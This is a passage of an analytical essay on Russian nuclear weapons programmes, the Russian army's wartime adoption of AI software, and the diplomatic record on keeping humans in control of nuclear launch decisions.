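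The public evidence on all this comes from few sources. Boltenkov and Dmitry Kornev, the two analysts whom Izvestia quoted on Poseidon in 2026, also co-authored the 2015 article that Topychkanov cites for the trailing antenna, so their agreement over the years is not independent confirmation.

### Tests and delays

In late October 2025 Putin announced a successful test of Burevestnik, a cruise missile whose nuclear reactor is meant to give it almost unlimited range. A few days later, on 29 October, he announced a successful test of Poseidon, which is also nuclear-powered. Desyatnikov argues that the display backfired. Trump seems to have mistaken tests of nuclear engines for nuclear explosions and ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing, and the Kremlin then had to explain that there had been no nuclear explosions. Desyatnikov's article is an opinion piece that sets out to show that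 Russian nuclear threats are hollow, but the episode does suggest that announcing weapons to frighten people can backfire.

Work on Poseidon has advanced since. Russia launched the submarine Khabarovsk at Severodvinsk in November 2025. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reported in August 2026 that it was undergoing trials in the White Sea. Putin said in July that Russia was moving toward finishing Poseidon and putting it on combat duty, which implies that it had done neither yet. According to Izvestia's experts, the navy may receive the submarine in one or two years, and the first Poseidons may go on duty before 2030. Meanwhile, an older submarine, the Belgorod, is probably carrying out the Poseidon tests. Topychkanov wrote in 2019 that Russia planned to bring Poseidon into service by the end of its armaments programme in 2027.

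Burevestnik's development has been slower. Putin had already announced a test two years before the one in 2025, as Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) shows. In August 2026 both of the aircraft that Russia uses to track such flights arrived on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, a sign of another test according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). The missile flies below the speed of sound. At 900 kilometres per hour it would need about nine hours to cover 8,000 kilometres, and because it travels through air, it would be much easier to contact than Poseidon. Podvig, quoted by Desyatnikov, says no other country has built one because "it's not a very effective weapon".

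Industrial weakness is enough to explain these delays, so they are not good evidence that officers hesitate to field autonomous weapons. Sarmat is also at least five years late, though it is a familiar kind of large silo-based missile, intended to replace a Soviet one, and its software has no new autonomy. Russia was supposed to deploy it by 2020, but Putin admitted in October 2025 that it was still not deployed. In November 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies found signs in satellite images that Russia was preparing it for duty, although Murdoch (2026), in *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures*, reports that doubts about its reliability remain.

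### Did autonomy move from retaliation to strike weapons?

These programmes can help to test a forecast that Topychkanov made in 2019. He thought Russia might replace its defensive nuclear posture with an offensive one built around limited pre-emptive strikes. Perimeter would then matter less, because it exists to set off mass retaliation. Russia would need weapons for limited use, and he gave Poseidon as an example. Autonomy might therefore move from warning and retaliation systems to the weapons themselves.

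He was right that autonomous strike weapons would become more important. Poseidon has gone from engine trials to a full test, and its dedicated submarine is at sea. Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle that also has to guide itself, is already in service.

Moscow seems to have added autonomy to its weapons while also modernising its retaliation systems, including Perimeter and the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen. Topychkanov, by contrast, expected one kind of system to replace the other.

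The change of posture that was supposed to cause the shift has not clearly happened either. The 2024 doctrine lowered the threshold for nuclear use without announcing pre-emptive strikes. Poseidon was also an odd example of a weapon for limited use. A commander who wanted to stop a conventional attack could hardly wait 80 hours, and a megaton-class explosion on a coast is hardly a limited strike. Boltenkov describes it as a weapon of retaliation, which better explains the years spent on a vehicle that is slow but hard to intercept.

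If Poseidon is a retaliatory weapon, it could reduce the pressure to automate the launch decision by making leaders more confident that some weapons would survive any attack. But Russia's ballistic missile submarines already provide some of that confidence, and Moscow maintained Perimeter anyway. Poseidon would also still need a person or a machine to send it the order.

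## Since 2022: the war in Ukraine and the army's adoption of AI

Since February 2022, the war in Ukraine has given Russia's non-nuclear forces a chance to try out new software in combat, which its nuclear forces have not had. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a colonel in Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces who says drones account for up to 80 percent of fire missions. It also reports that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day. Coordinating that many drones and guns requires software, and the Russian army had little that worked when it invaded.

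The Russian army has acquired a good deal of AI since 2022, much of it from outside the defence industry. The war is therefore a recent test of whether Russian officers resist new technology. Its implications for nuclear command are less clear.

### One system for all the forces

From the early 2000s the defence ministry tried to build a single automated command system linking sensors, headquarters and weapons at every level. When a reconnaissance team found a target, the system was meant to show it on a shared map and send the order to fire to a gun without anybody retyping it. The ministry began with standards for terminology, system design and data exchange. In 2013 it adopted a common platform, Astra Linux, a Russian operating system whose code the ministry's own engineers could inspect.

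These foundations did not produce a working system for troops at the front. The version for tactical units appeared at the Kavkaz 2016 exercise and was in production by 2018. According to CSIS, its data links were unreliable, units integrated it inconsistently, and it had limited resistance to electronic warfare. These faults are serious because a unit that loses its link to the shared map may see only outdated enemy positions.

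CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The ministry relied on Soviet-era state institutes that are good at building missiles and jamming equipment. They lacked the people and methods for software that needs constant revision. The institutes still relied largely on paper questionnaires to find out what users needed before starting development. Several organisations held the necessary data, but none was clearly responsible for it.

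Pavel Luzin, writing in Riddle before the 2022 invasion, thought poor training of officers and junior commanders limited what the new systems could achieve. He also described distrust between the political leadership and the armed forces, and within the military hierarchy. The ministry's main institute for command systems was advertising for a researcher in applied mathematics at $404 to $538 a month.

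Luzin expected a unified system to pass information and responsibility upward until the centre was overloaded. In autumn 2020, the national command centre in Moscow directly managed the journey of a group of peacekeepers from their base in the Volga region to an airfield.

The ministry wanted a far more ambitious machine than it could build, so none of this looks like distrust of machines. The failure also helps explain why nuclear automation had gone better. Signal, the Soviet launch-order system of 1967, had to carry a small set of fixed commands to known command posts, whereas a battlefield network has to carry almost any information between units that move, lose their radios and get destroyed.

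### Hikers' maps and volunteers' software

Soldiers filled the gap with civilian programs. They used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to mark targets and plan routes. They used Discord, a chat service built for gamers, to stream drone video and coordinate attacks. In early 2025, a doctored version of AlpineQuest circulated and stole users' locations, contacts and files. The Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it because they had nothing comparable.

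Civilian engineers and volunteers then began writing replacements. The most widespread is Glaz/Groza ("eye" and "thunderstorm"), whose developer is unknown. CSIS describes how it directs artillery:

1. A drone operator puts the crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz, which runs on the drone's remote controller, extracts the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet.
2. Groza, on the tablet, shows the target on a map and uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun.
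3. The fire direction officer sends the result to the gun crew.
4. When the first shell lands, the drone operator moves the crosshair to the point of impact, and Groza calculates a correction.

This cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. It needs only arithmetic and a working link, not machine learning, so Vasily Burenok would presumably object to calling it AI. It is also simple in the sense Soviet tank designers used, because a soldier can learn it quickly. One drone school teaches it in a ten-day programme.

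Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which already had an automated system called Delta. CSIS thinks Russia is slower to invent such tools but quick to spread those that work.

### Svod

In August 2025, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, the ministry's own "situational awareness" system. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, it gathers satellite data, aerial photographs and reconnaissance reports, and processes them partly with AI. CSIS was unsure whether Svod was a new design or a reworking of earlier projects.

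Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister responsible for digital technology, described it to the newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 as an "ecosystem" of digital services that share data and security tools. It gives troops information on subjects such as enemy aircraft, electronic warfare and engineering works. Neighbouring units can use it to share targets. The ministry's television channel Zvezda reports that any soldier with an authorised device can use it, not just commanders.

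A pilot began in the "Centre" grouping in 2025, and that December Belousov ordered the ministry to introduce Svod in every grouping by September 2026. Shcherbinin says the ministry met the deadline, since all six groupings fighting in Ukraine were using Svod's services "to one extent or another" that month. This could be true even if only a few units in each grouping were using them, and Shcherbinin was reporting on an order from his own superior. He said the next job was to add users and services and to train instructors.

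Shcherbinin says that Svod gives people information and lets them exchange it. He insists that it is not an automated system for commanding troops, and that the command system is separate. This seems to contradict Major General Konstantin Nechaev, a commander in the "Centre" grouping, who told Belousov in July 2026 that Svod had made "automated" fire possible. The two descriptions are compatible if Svod supplies the target and people still decide whether to shoot. In Sergei Karakayev's terms, the firing would be automated but not automatic.

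The ministry may also have practical reasons to avoid the older label. People associate it with two decades of disappointment, and a large body of military standards governs automated command systems. Developers can expand a collection of services one piece at a time and repair it while it is in use. When a soldier reports a fault through a secure telephone or a chatbot, the developers correct it and send an update to everyone.

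According to Lenta.ru, Shcherbinin accepts the comparison with Delta but says the two systems differ mainly in the number and quality of their data sources, the speed of processing and the quality of communication links. Poor links were already a major problem with Svod's predecessor.

### Good eyes, poor reading

Engineers rate the readiness of new technology from 1, where only the basic principle is known, to 9, where the system has been proven in use. CSIS reports that Russian military specialists rate the processing of images, sound and other signals at 6 to 9, but the processing of language at only 1 to 3.

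Images are easier partly because the war produces so many of them. In 2025 Belousov had the army create a database of drone strikes, with video, data from the aircraft and the results of each attack. Developers use it to train recognition software. Every video carries the operator's personal number, which makes it hard to falsify results and lets instructors follow each pilot's progress. So the database also helps commanders check on their own people, though any army would want honest strike reports.

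Language matters because staff work is largely paperwork. One Russian analysis found that commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time preparing, presenting and approving documents. When CSIS wrote its study, the armed forces had no certified AI for this work.

By July 2026 that had begun to change. Shcherbinin told a ministry board that command bodies were using a local reference system based on a large language model in their daily work, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. In November he described a second system, in which several AI agents work together on documents marked "for official use". It makes tables and condenses long documents. More than 1,400 people had used it the previous day, according to Zvezda.

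These systems show that the low readiness figures are out of date for office work. But summarising a regulation is much easier than advising a general, and a reader can check the summary against the original.

AI that recommends targets is further along. Shcherbinin told Kommersant that the ministry was introducing AI that merges intelligence from several sources, identifies objects and recommends which to attack. It can also recommend a weapon by comparing speed, range, accuracy and cost. Some of this software is undergoing combat trials, and he compared it to products from the American companies Palantir and Anduril.

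The state news agency RIA Novosti reported this as AI "that makes it possible to take decisions on the battlefield". The phrase could mean that the software helps officers decide or that it decides for them, but the remark the agency quotes from Shcherbinin supports only the first reading. Likewise, in the Russian military writing that CSIS reviewed, AI processes data and forecasts losses or the speed of an advance, and the commander chooses a plan.

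In practice, human control is looser over small weapons. A defence industry source told the news agency TASS in 2025 that new drones could lock on to a target and reach it "without operator participation", according to the Jamestown Foundation. The purpose is to defeat jamming by removing the need for a radio link in the drone's last seconds. A person may still have picked the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone. Poseidon has the same recall problem, but for days instead of seconds and with a much larger warhead.

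### Foreign chips and borrowed models

In November 2025 Vladimir Putin called critical dependence on foreign AI unacceptable, but CSIS found Russian developers adapting foreign models for military use. They use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, such as the French Mistral, the American LLaMA and the Chinese Qwen. They run these on closed networks so that no data leaves the country. Using foreign models saves Russia the cost of training its own large models and gives it much of the benefit of foreign progress.

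Russia still relies on foreign chips for AI. In December 2025 the Russian company Delta Computers presented what it called the country's most powerful AI platform, which runs on Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia accelerators. Its founder had earlier admitted that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". The V2U reconnaissance drone uses a small Nvidia computer to navigate without satellites. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Russia hopes to master 28-nanometre production, a technology from 2011, by 2030. According to a website linked to the government's AI programme, the country is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI.

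This dependence should matter more to nuclear forces than to a drone unit, which loses a drone if a smuggled chip fails. Officers in a warning centre would also have to wonder whether a foreign intelligence service had tampered with the chip on the way.

Some military AI does not need imported technology. According to CSIS, the developers of Platform-GNS, a Russian toolkit for building image-recognition software, give it free to defence companies and ministry organisations. One version runs on the Russian Elbrus and NeuroMatrix processors. If nuclear forces insist on domestic hardware, they will therefore find it easier to adopt a program that sorts radar images than a large language model that advises generals.

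### How much did the war change attitudes?

The defence ministry is now willing to use software that is unfinished or written by outsiders. Shcherbinin says in Kommersant's *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026) that the ministry used to hand all new digital work to the defence industry. It now wants to write the most critical systems itself and train the specialists it needs, partly with civilian help. A ten-year digital transformation plan covers these changes, with most of the work due in the near future.

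He has also described "military-technical experiments", which let the ministry try AI tools that current rules do not allow. According to Kommersant, the ministry can limit an experiment to certain users or a separate part of the network, assess the risks and then decide what wider use would require.

The Russian military had shown little resistance to AI before the war. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) finds that Russian military writers expect technology eventually to replace people in military operations, but insist on human control for now. Chatham House had already observed a readiness to try unfinished systems in 2021. The main obstacles before 2022 were slow institutes and a lack of equipment, and the war gave the defence ministry a reason to work around them.

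Soldiers also adopted a hikers' app and a gamers' chat service instead of waiting for proven equipment, because both were available and easy to use. This fits a preference for simplicity but hardly fits a distrust of new technology.

### What could carry over to nuclear forces

Russian armies learned to use this software under conditions that nuclear forces mostly lack.

The most obvious difference is in the consequences of an error. If Groza produces a wrong coordinate, the shell may miss or kill the wrong people, but the drone operator sees where it landed and can correct the next one, while nobody can correct a nuclear launch. This difference does not apply to every nuclear task, since a poor forecast of when a pump will fail does little more harm in a missile regiment than in a tank brigade.

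Nuclear forces also lack data, and the scale of the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose a program fails with probability *p* each time it is used. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough successes to push that chance under 5 percent, which takes about

*n* = 3/*p*.

Showing that targeting software fails less than once in 1,000 uses would take about 3,000 uses without a failure. The army could reach that number in ten days if each of its 300 daily strikes tested the software. By the same method, showing that a warning program raises a false alarm less than once a century would take 300 years of operation without one. Replaying old radar recordings could shorten this, but it would test only for false alarms, not for missed attacks.

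Bendett reported in 2023 that some Russian researchers believe a network trained on manuals and experts' knowledge cannot go beyond them, whereas a commander's whole life experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle". The best language models have probably weakened this argument since then. It still applies to early warning, where Stanislav Petrov's doubts rested partly on what he thought a real American attack would look like.

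The army improved by learning from failures. The earlier system's data links broke down, the hikers' app leaked, and developers built replacements. Nuclear commanders can learn from exercises and false alarms, as Soviet officers did, but they cannot put a faulty launch system into service and fix it as soldiers complain. Frequent updates are also dangerous, because each one could introduce a fault or carry malicious code. Shcherbinin has warned that teams of AI agents can find as many weaknesses in minutes as skilled hackers would find in a month, which is a good reason to keep nuclear networks away from systems like Svod.

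The new document system handles papers marked "for official use", which need much less protection than nuclear orders would. Certification rules may therefore keep such software out of nuclear command for years. But a cautious nuclear force would want to start the same way, with an experiment on a closed network with a few approved users.

Secrecy excludes volunteers, who contributed most, from work on nuclear command. They could write Glaz/Groza because soldiers told them what they needed and tested the results. Nobody outside a few institutes can work that way on software for a nuclear command post, so the job would fall to organisations like those that failed to build the single command system. Those organisations do have long experience with missiles, and nuclear command needs reliability more than weekly changes.

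### Do wartime habits spread upward?

There are good reasons to expect the nuclear forces to adopt AI too. The same ministry runs the conventional and nuclear forces, and officers who relied on AI in Ukraine will rise to senior posts. Shcherbinin argues that future wars will produce more data than people can handle without AI, and Lieutenant Colonel Zhuravlev made the same argument about radar. CNAS judges that Russia is likely to use AI in commanding its nuclear forces. It adds that if Russia sees itself falling behind, it may feel more vulnerable and accept greater risks, much as Horowitz's theory would predict.

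The Jamestown Foundation thinks AI has begun to spread to the nuclear forces, because the armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 covers them and, it adds, Poseidon. Its evidence on Poseidon is thin, since its source for the programme's contents is an article dated 1 November 2025, almost two months before the Kremlin finalised the programme. Money for AI in "nuclear forces" could also go to repairs or guard robots.

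Nuclear forces may instead remain separate from the army's adoption of AI. They have their own commanders, networks and traditions, and they are not losing units every week for lack of better software. CSIS argues that Russia has put its effort into AI where data are plentiful and combat quickly shows whether it works. If commanders learn from the war to be selective and apply the same test to nuclear forces, they will limit automation at about the point the missile forces' own writers already favor, short of the launch decision.

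Bad habits from the war might spread to nuclear command even if the software is not adopted there. Luzin warned that officers might follow a machine's advice to escape responsibility, or ignore the machine altogether. An officer who has spent years approving targets within minutes, and has rarely regretted it, may decide just as quickly in a warning centre.

To decide between the two accounts, we need evidence that one predicts and the other does not. Finding AI somewhere in the missile forces would not be enough, because their engineers were already proposing it before 2022.

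| Possible evidence | If habits spread upward | If nuclear forces stay apart |
|---|---|---|
| AI for repairs, supply or guarding missile bases | Expected | Also expected |
| Svod's developers working for missile units | Expected | Unlikely |
| Drone-war officers in senior nuclear posts | Expected, with new projects following them | Few, or no change after they arrive |
| An experiment with learning software at the warning centre | Expected within a few years | Unlikely without a long period of parallel running |
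| Smaller duty shifts at command posts | Possible later | Unlikely |

Outsiders could probably see the appointments and perhaps some of the contracts, but they are unlikely to hear of an experiment at the warning centre unless an official mentions it. At the ministry's July 2026 board meeting, Shcherbinin reported that the ministry had approved separate digital plans for various services and branches of the armed forces. The Strategic Missile Forces may well have one. Outsiders could also look for that plan's list of permitted tasks, which would be better evidence than anything the army has done in Ukraine.

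## 2022 to 2026: what Russia has said about human control

Four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. Russia has made no equivalent promise that is publicly known, and in 2025 it voted against a UN resolution that called for one. Yet in October 2026 Vladimir Putin warned that any algorithm would have treated the false alarm of 1983 as grounds for launching missiles.

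### What the other powers promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly invited Russia and China to make a similar statement. China made a narrower one that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

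The 2022 wording extends to early warning and advice, which inform a decision, and to transmission, which carries it out. The US-Chinese wording covers only the decision, so a government could let software detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person then agreed.

A third text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is broader. In this resolution, which Mexico proposed, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" matters for Russia because Perimeter probably runs on simple if-then rules, so a promise about AI alone would not cover it.

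The hardest case for all three texts is an automatic mode like the one Viktor Khalin says Perimeter now has, because the leaders could say that switching it on counts as the human decision.

| Text | What it covers | Would it rule out such a mode? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Every action "critical" to informing or executing the decision | Probably, since nobody would take part in the final steps |
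| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Arguable either way |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | The whole command system, with or without AI | Probably, unless the power to cancel counts as oversight |

The Assembly also took note of earlier pledges by China, the United States, France and Britain, and urged other governments to make similar ones. It cited none from Russia. Mexico had been consulting governments about the draft since July 2025, so Russia had months to point to a pledge of its own. The omission is good evidence, though not proof, that Russia had not made one by then.

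Russia's nearest equivalents are Sergei Karakayev's remark that the system for sending launch orders is automated but not automatic, and the 2024 doctrine, under which the president decides on nuclear use. Both describe the current arrangement without committing Russia to keeping it.

### How Russia voted

Russia had opposed UN texts on military AI before the nuclear one came up. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. Fifteen countries abstained, including China, India, Israel and Ukraine.

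The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved Mexico's nuclear draft the next year by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) dates the vote to 6 November, but it almost certainly took place on 31 October. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives that date for another draft in the same group, and by 3 November delegates were already explaining their votes on Mexico's draft. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

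No nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia and the United States both voted against it.

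| State | Known pledge of human control | Nuclear AI text, 2025 | Wider military AI text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 and 2024 | Against | Against |
| Britain and France | 2022 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| China | 2024 | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Russia | None | Against | Against |

Russia's vote against the nuclear resolution is little evidence of its plans. Britain and France also voted no, although they had already promised most of what the Assembly was demanding. A government may oppose a resolution because it dislikes the wording, or because it does not want countries without nuclear weapons to supervise those that have them. The absence of a Russian pledge is more informative, since Russia could have made one in its own words and still voted no.

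### Moscow's reasons and the replies

The day before the committee voted, Russia's delegate gave several reasons for opposing the draft and urged other countries to vote against it too, according to an automatically generated transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

His first objection was to treating AI in nuclear command separately from the rest of strategic stability. Russia uses "strategic stability" to cover missile defence and precision conventional weapons as well, so it may see a promise on human control as something to trade in a larger negotiation. China, however, made its statement with the United States without such a bargain.

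The delegate also wanted the discussion to take place mainly among nuclear-armed states because it touches "extremely sensitive issues". Australia, which supported the draft, agreed that those states are ultimately responsible for managing the risks. But this objection is about where to hold the discussion, and the US-Chinese statement came out of the kind of meeting Russia prefers. Russia could therefore offer the United States the same statement without contradicting its objection.

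His third complaint was that the draft was premature. He argued that governments still had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. This is the best of the Russian arguments. Su and colleagues found the same disagreement about terms, and the possible loophole for Perimeter shows that it matters in practice. Even Switzerland, which voted in favour, complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons.

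Still, vague terms are a reason to write a more precise pledge. Russia could promise not to launch any nuclear weapon unless a named official gives the order after an attack has been reported. This pledge would not need to define AI. Russia could also say whether the rule applies to Perimeter.

Russia has not always waited for agreed definitions. Kommersant reported that in November 2026 another UN committee adopted Russia's own resolution on governing AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. The resolution calls for protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system but leaves out military uses. Russia is evidently willing to endorse broad principles for civilian AI, where they would constrain its armed forces very little.

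Other governments answered the charge that the draft was premature. Mexico's delegate pointed out that it created no new body or process and cost nothing, and said that failing to act could lead to a catastrophe. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate regretted that the nuclear powers had "elected to turn their back" despite Mexico's efforts to accommodate them, and objected to calling the risks merely possible.

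Some states without nuclear weapons also had reservations. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Switzerland thought the draft confused ordinary digital faults with weaknesses specific to AI, and that it should have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Better software might have recognised the sunlight that caused Soviet satellites to report a false missile attack in 1983. The Assembly did not ask for a blanket ban on AI in warning systems, which would rule out such improvements.

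*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The Assembly cannot bind its members, but it put the subject on its agenda for 2026, so governments that voted no would have to explain their position again.

### Putin at the Valdai Club

On 1 October 2026 Putin spoke at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, where he regularly takes questions from Russian and foreign experts. According to the state broadcaster Vesti, he said that people have intuition and can find unconventional solutions that are sometimes the only right ones. He then recalled how Stanislav Petrov had doubted a warning of five American missiles.

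Putin said "any algorithm" would have classified the warning as unambiguous grounds for launch on warning (*otvetno-vstrechny udar*). He added that AI can make weapons more effective but also makes future conflicts more destructive, and called the limits on its use in security "a question of humanity's survival".

This goes too far as a claim about software. An engineer could write a program that ignores attacks of fewer than 50 missiles, or one that waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning. Either would have handled the 1983 false alarm correctly. The Soviet computer classified the signals as an attack, but ordering a response was a separate step, and nobody had connected the two.

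Putin's underlying point is harder to dismiss, because engineers can write a rule for a false alarm that has already happened but not for a kind nobody has seen. A program written to ignore warnings of small attacks would also ignore a real attack designed to look small. A person may do no better, but can at least consider whether the warning makes sense given everything else that is happening.

Putin's choice of term also narrows what he ruled out. By most accounts, Perimeter launches only after nuclear explosions. There were none that night in 1983, so it should not have launched even in a fully automatic mode. Putin was criticising a machine that launches on a warning, whereas Khalin was describing one that retaliates after an attack has landed, so Putin could believe everything he said at Valdai and still approve the mode Khalin described.

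### What the statement is worth

Putin can change his position at any time. A remark at a conference has no legal force, and even his formal nuclear doctrine of 2020 lasted only four years. Positions can also shift quickly under a new president. Klare notes that the United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, objecting that the text might lead to centralised global control of the technology.

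Outsiders could not check compliance either, because engineers can change launch software unseen. Russia has also resisted verification work more broadly. On the day it explained its vote on AI, its delegate rejected a proposed UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament and said Moscow would give no weight to anything the group produced without Russians. The United States also opposed the group, citing its cost. Although the group would have studied disarmament rather than command software, it might have developed inspection practices that later agreements could use.

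The remark is more useful as evidence about Russian politics. RIA Novosti, the state news agency, reported it under a headline about the officer who saved the world from nuclear war. Zvezda, the defence ministry's television channel, said that an AI in Petrov's place might have brought on a full-scale nuclear war. Any official who proposed letting software launch missiles on a warning would now have to contradict a story that the president has told publicly and the ministry has repeated.

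Duty officers may also have noticed the speech. When a president praises Petrov for doubting his computer, officers have some reason to think that doubt is acceptable, but one speech will matter less than how their commanders treat the next person who overrules a machine.

The statement would be stronger evidence of restraint if Putin had risked something by making it. A clear promise that no machine will ever launch a Russian missile might weaken deterrence, because an enemy could then hope to prevent retaliation by killing everyone able to order it. Putin avoided that risk by talking about a false alarm. At about the same time, Life.ru was boasting of a neural network in the Dead Hand. The Russian government can reassure some audiences while frightening others as long as it never says exactly what Perimeter can do.

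The Assembly urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry out those policies. This would help more than another general pledge. Russia could describe which people must act before Perimeter launches and still keep codes and locations secret. Foreigners could not verify such an account, but Russian officers would know whether it was true, and a false account would be riskier to publish than a general pledge.

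### How each side reads the other

Moscow may have stayed silent simply because it dislikes making promises in a forum where non-nuclear states set the terms, or because it wants to keep an automatic option. The second explanation is alarming, and events made it easier for Americans to believe. Putin announced the Poseidon test on 29 October 2025, and Russia's delegate rejected Mexico's draft the next day. On 3 November, the American delegate accused Russia of pursuing "novel and destabilizing" nuclear systems and cited Poseidon.

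Russians have similar reasons to discount what Washington says. The United States promised human control in 2022 and again in 2024, then voted against a resolution demanding it. A Russian planner who shares Vasily Burenok's low opinion of the Pentagon's ethical principles would dismiss the pledge as publicity and take the vote as the real policy. But Washington explained its opposition to the wider resolution as a refusal to accept global regulation of AI, which does not show whether humans would control its missile launches.

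Each government can therefore see its own "no" as a procedural objection and the other's as a sign of intent. This mistake could reinforce itself. If American officials conclude that Russia is automating retaliation, they will be more willing to listen to Americans who advocate an automated response, such as Lowther and McGiffin. Russian officials who read those proposals would have more reason to think the American pledge is empty, and less reason to make one themselves.
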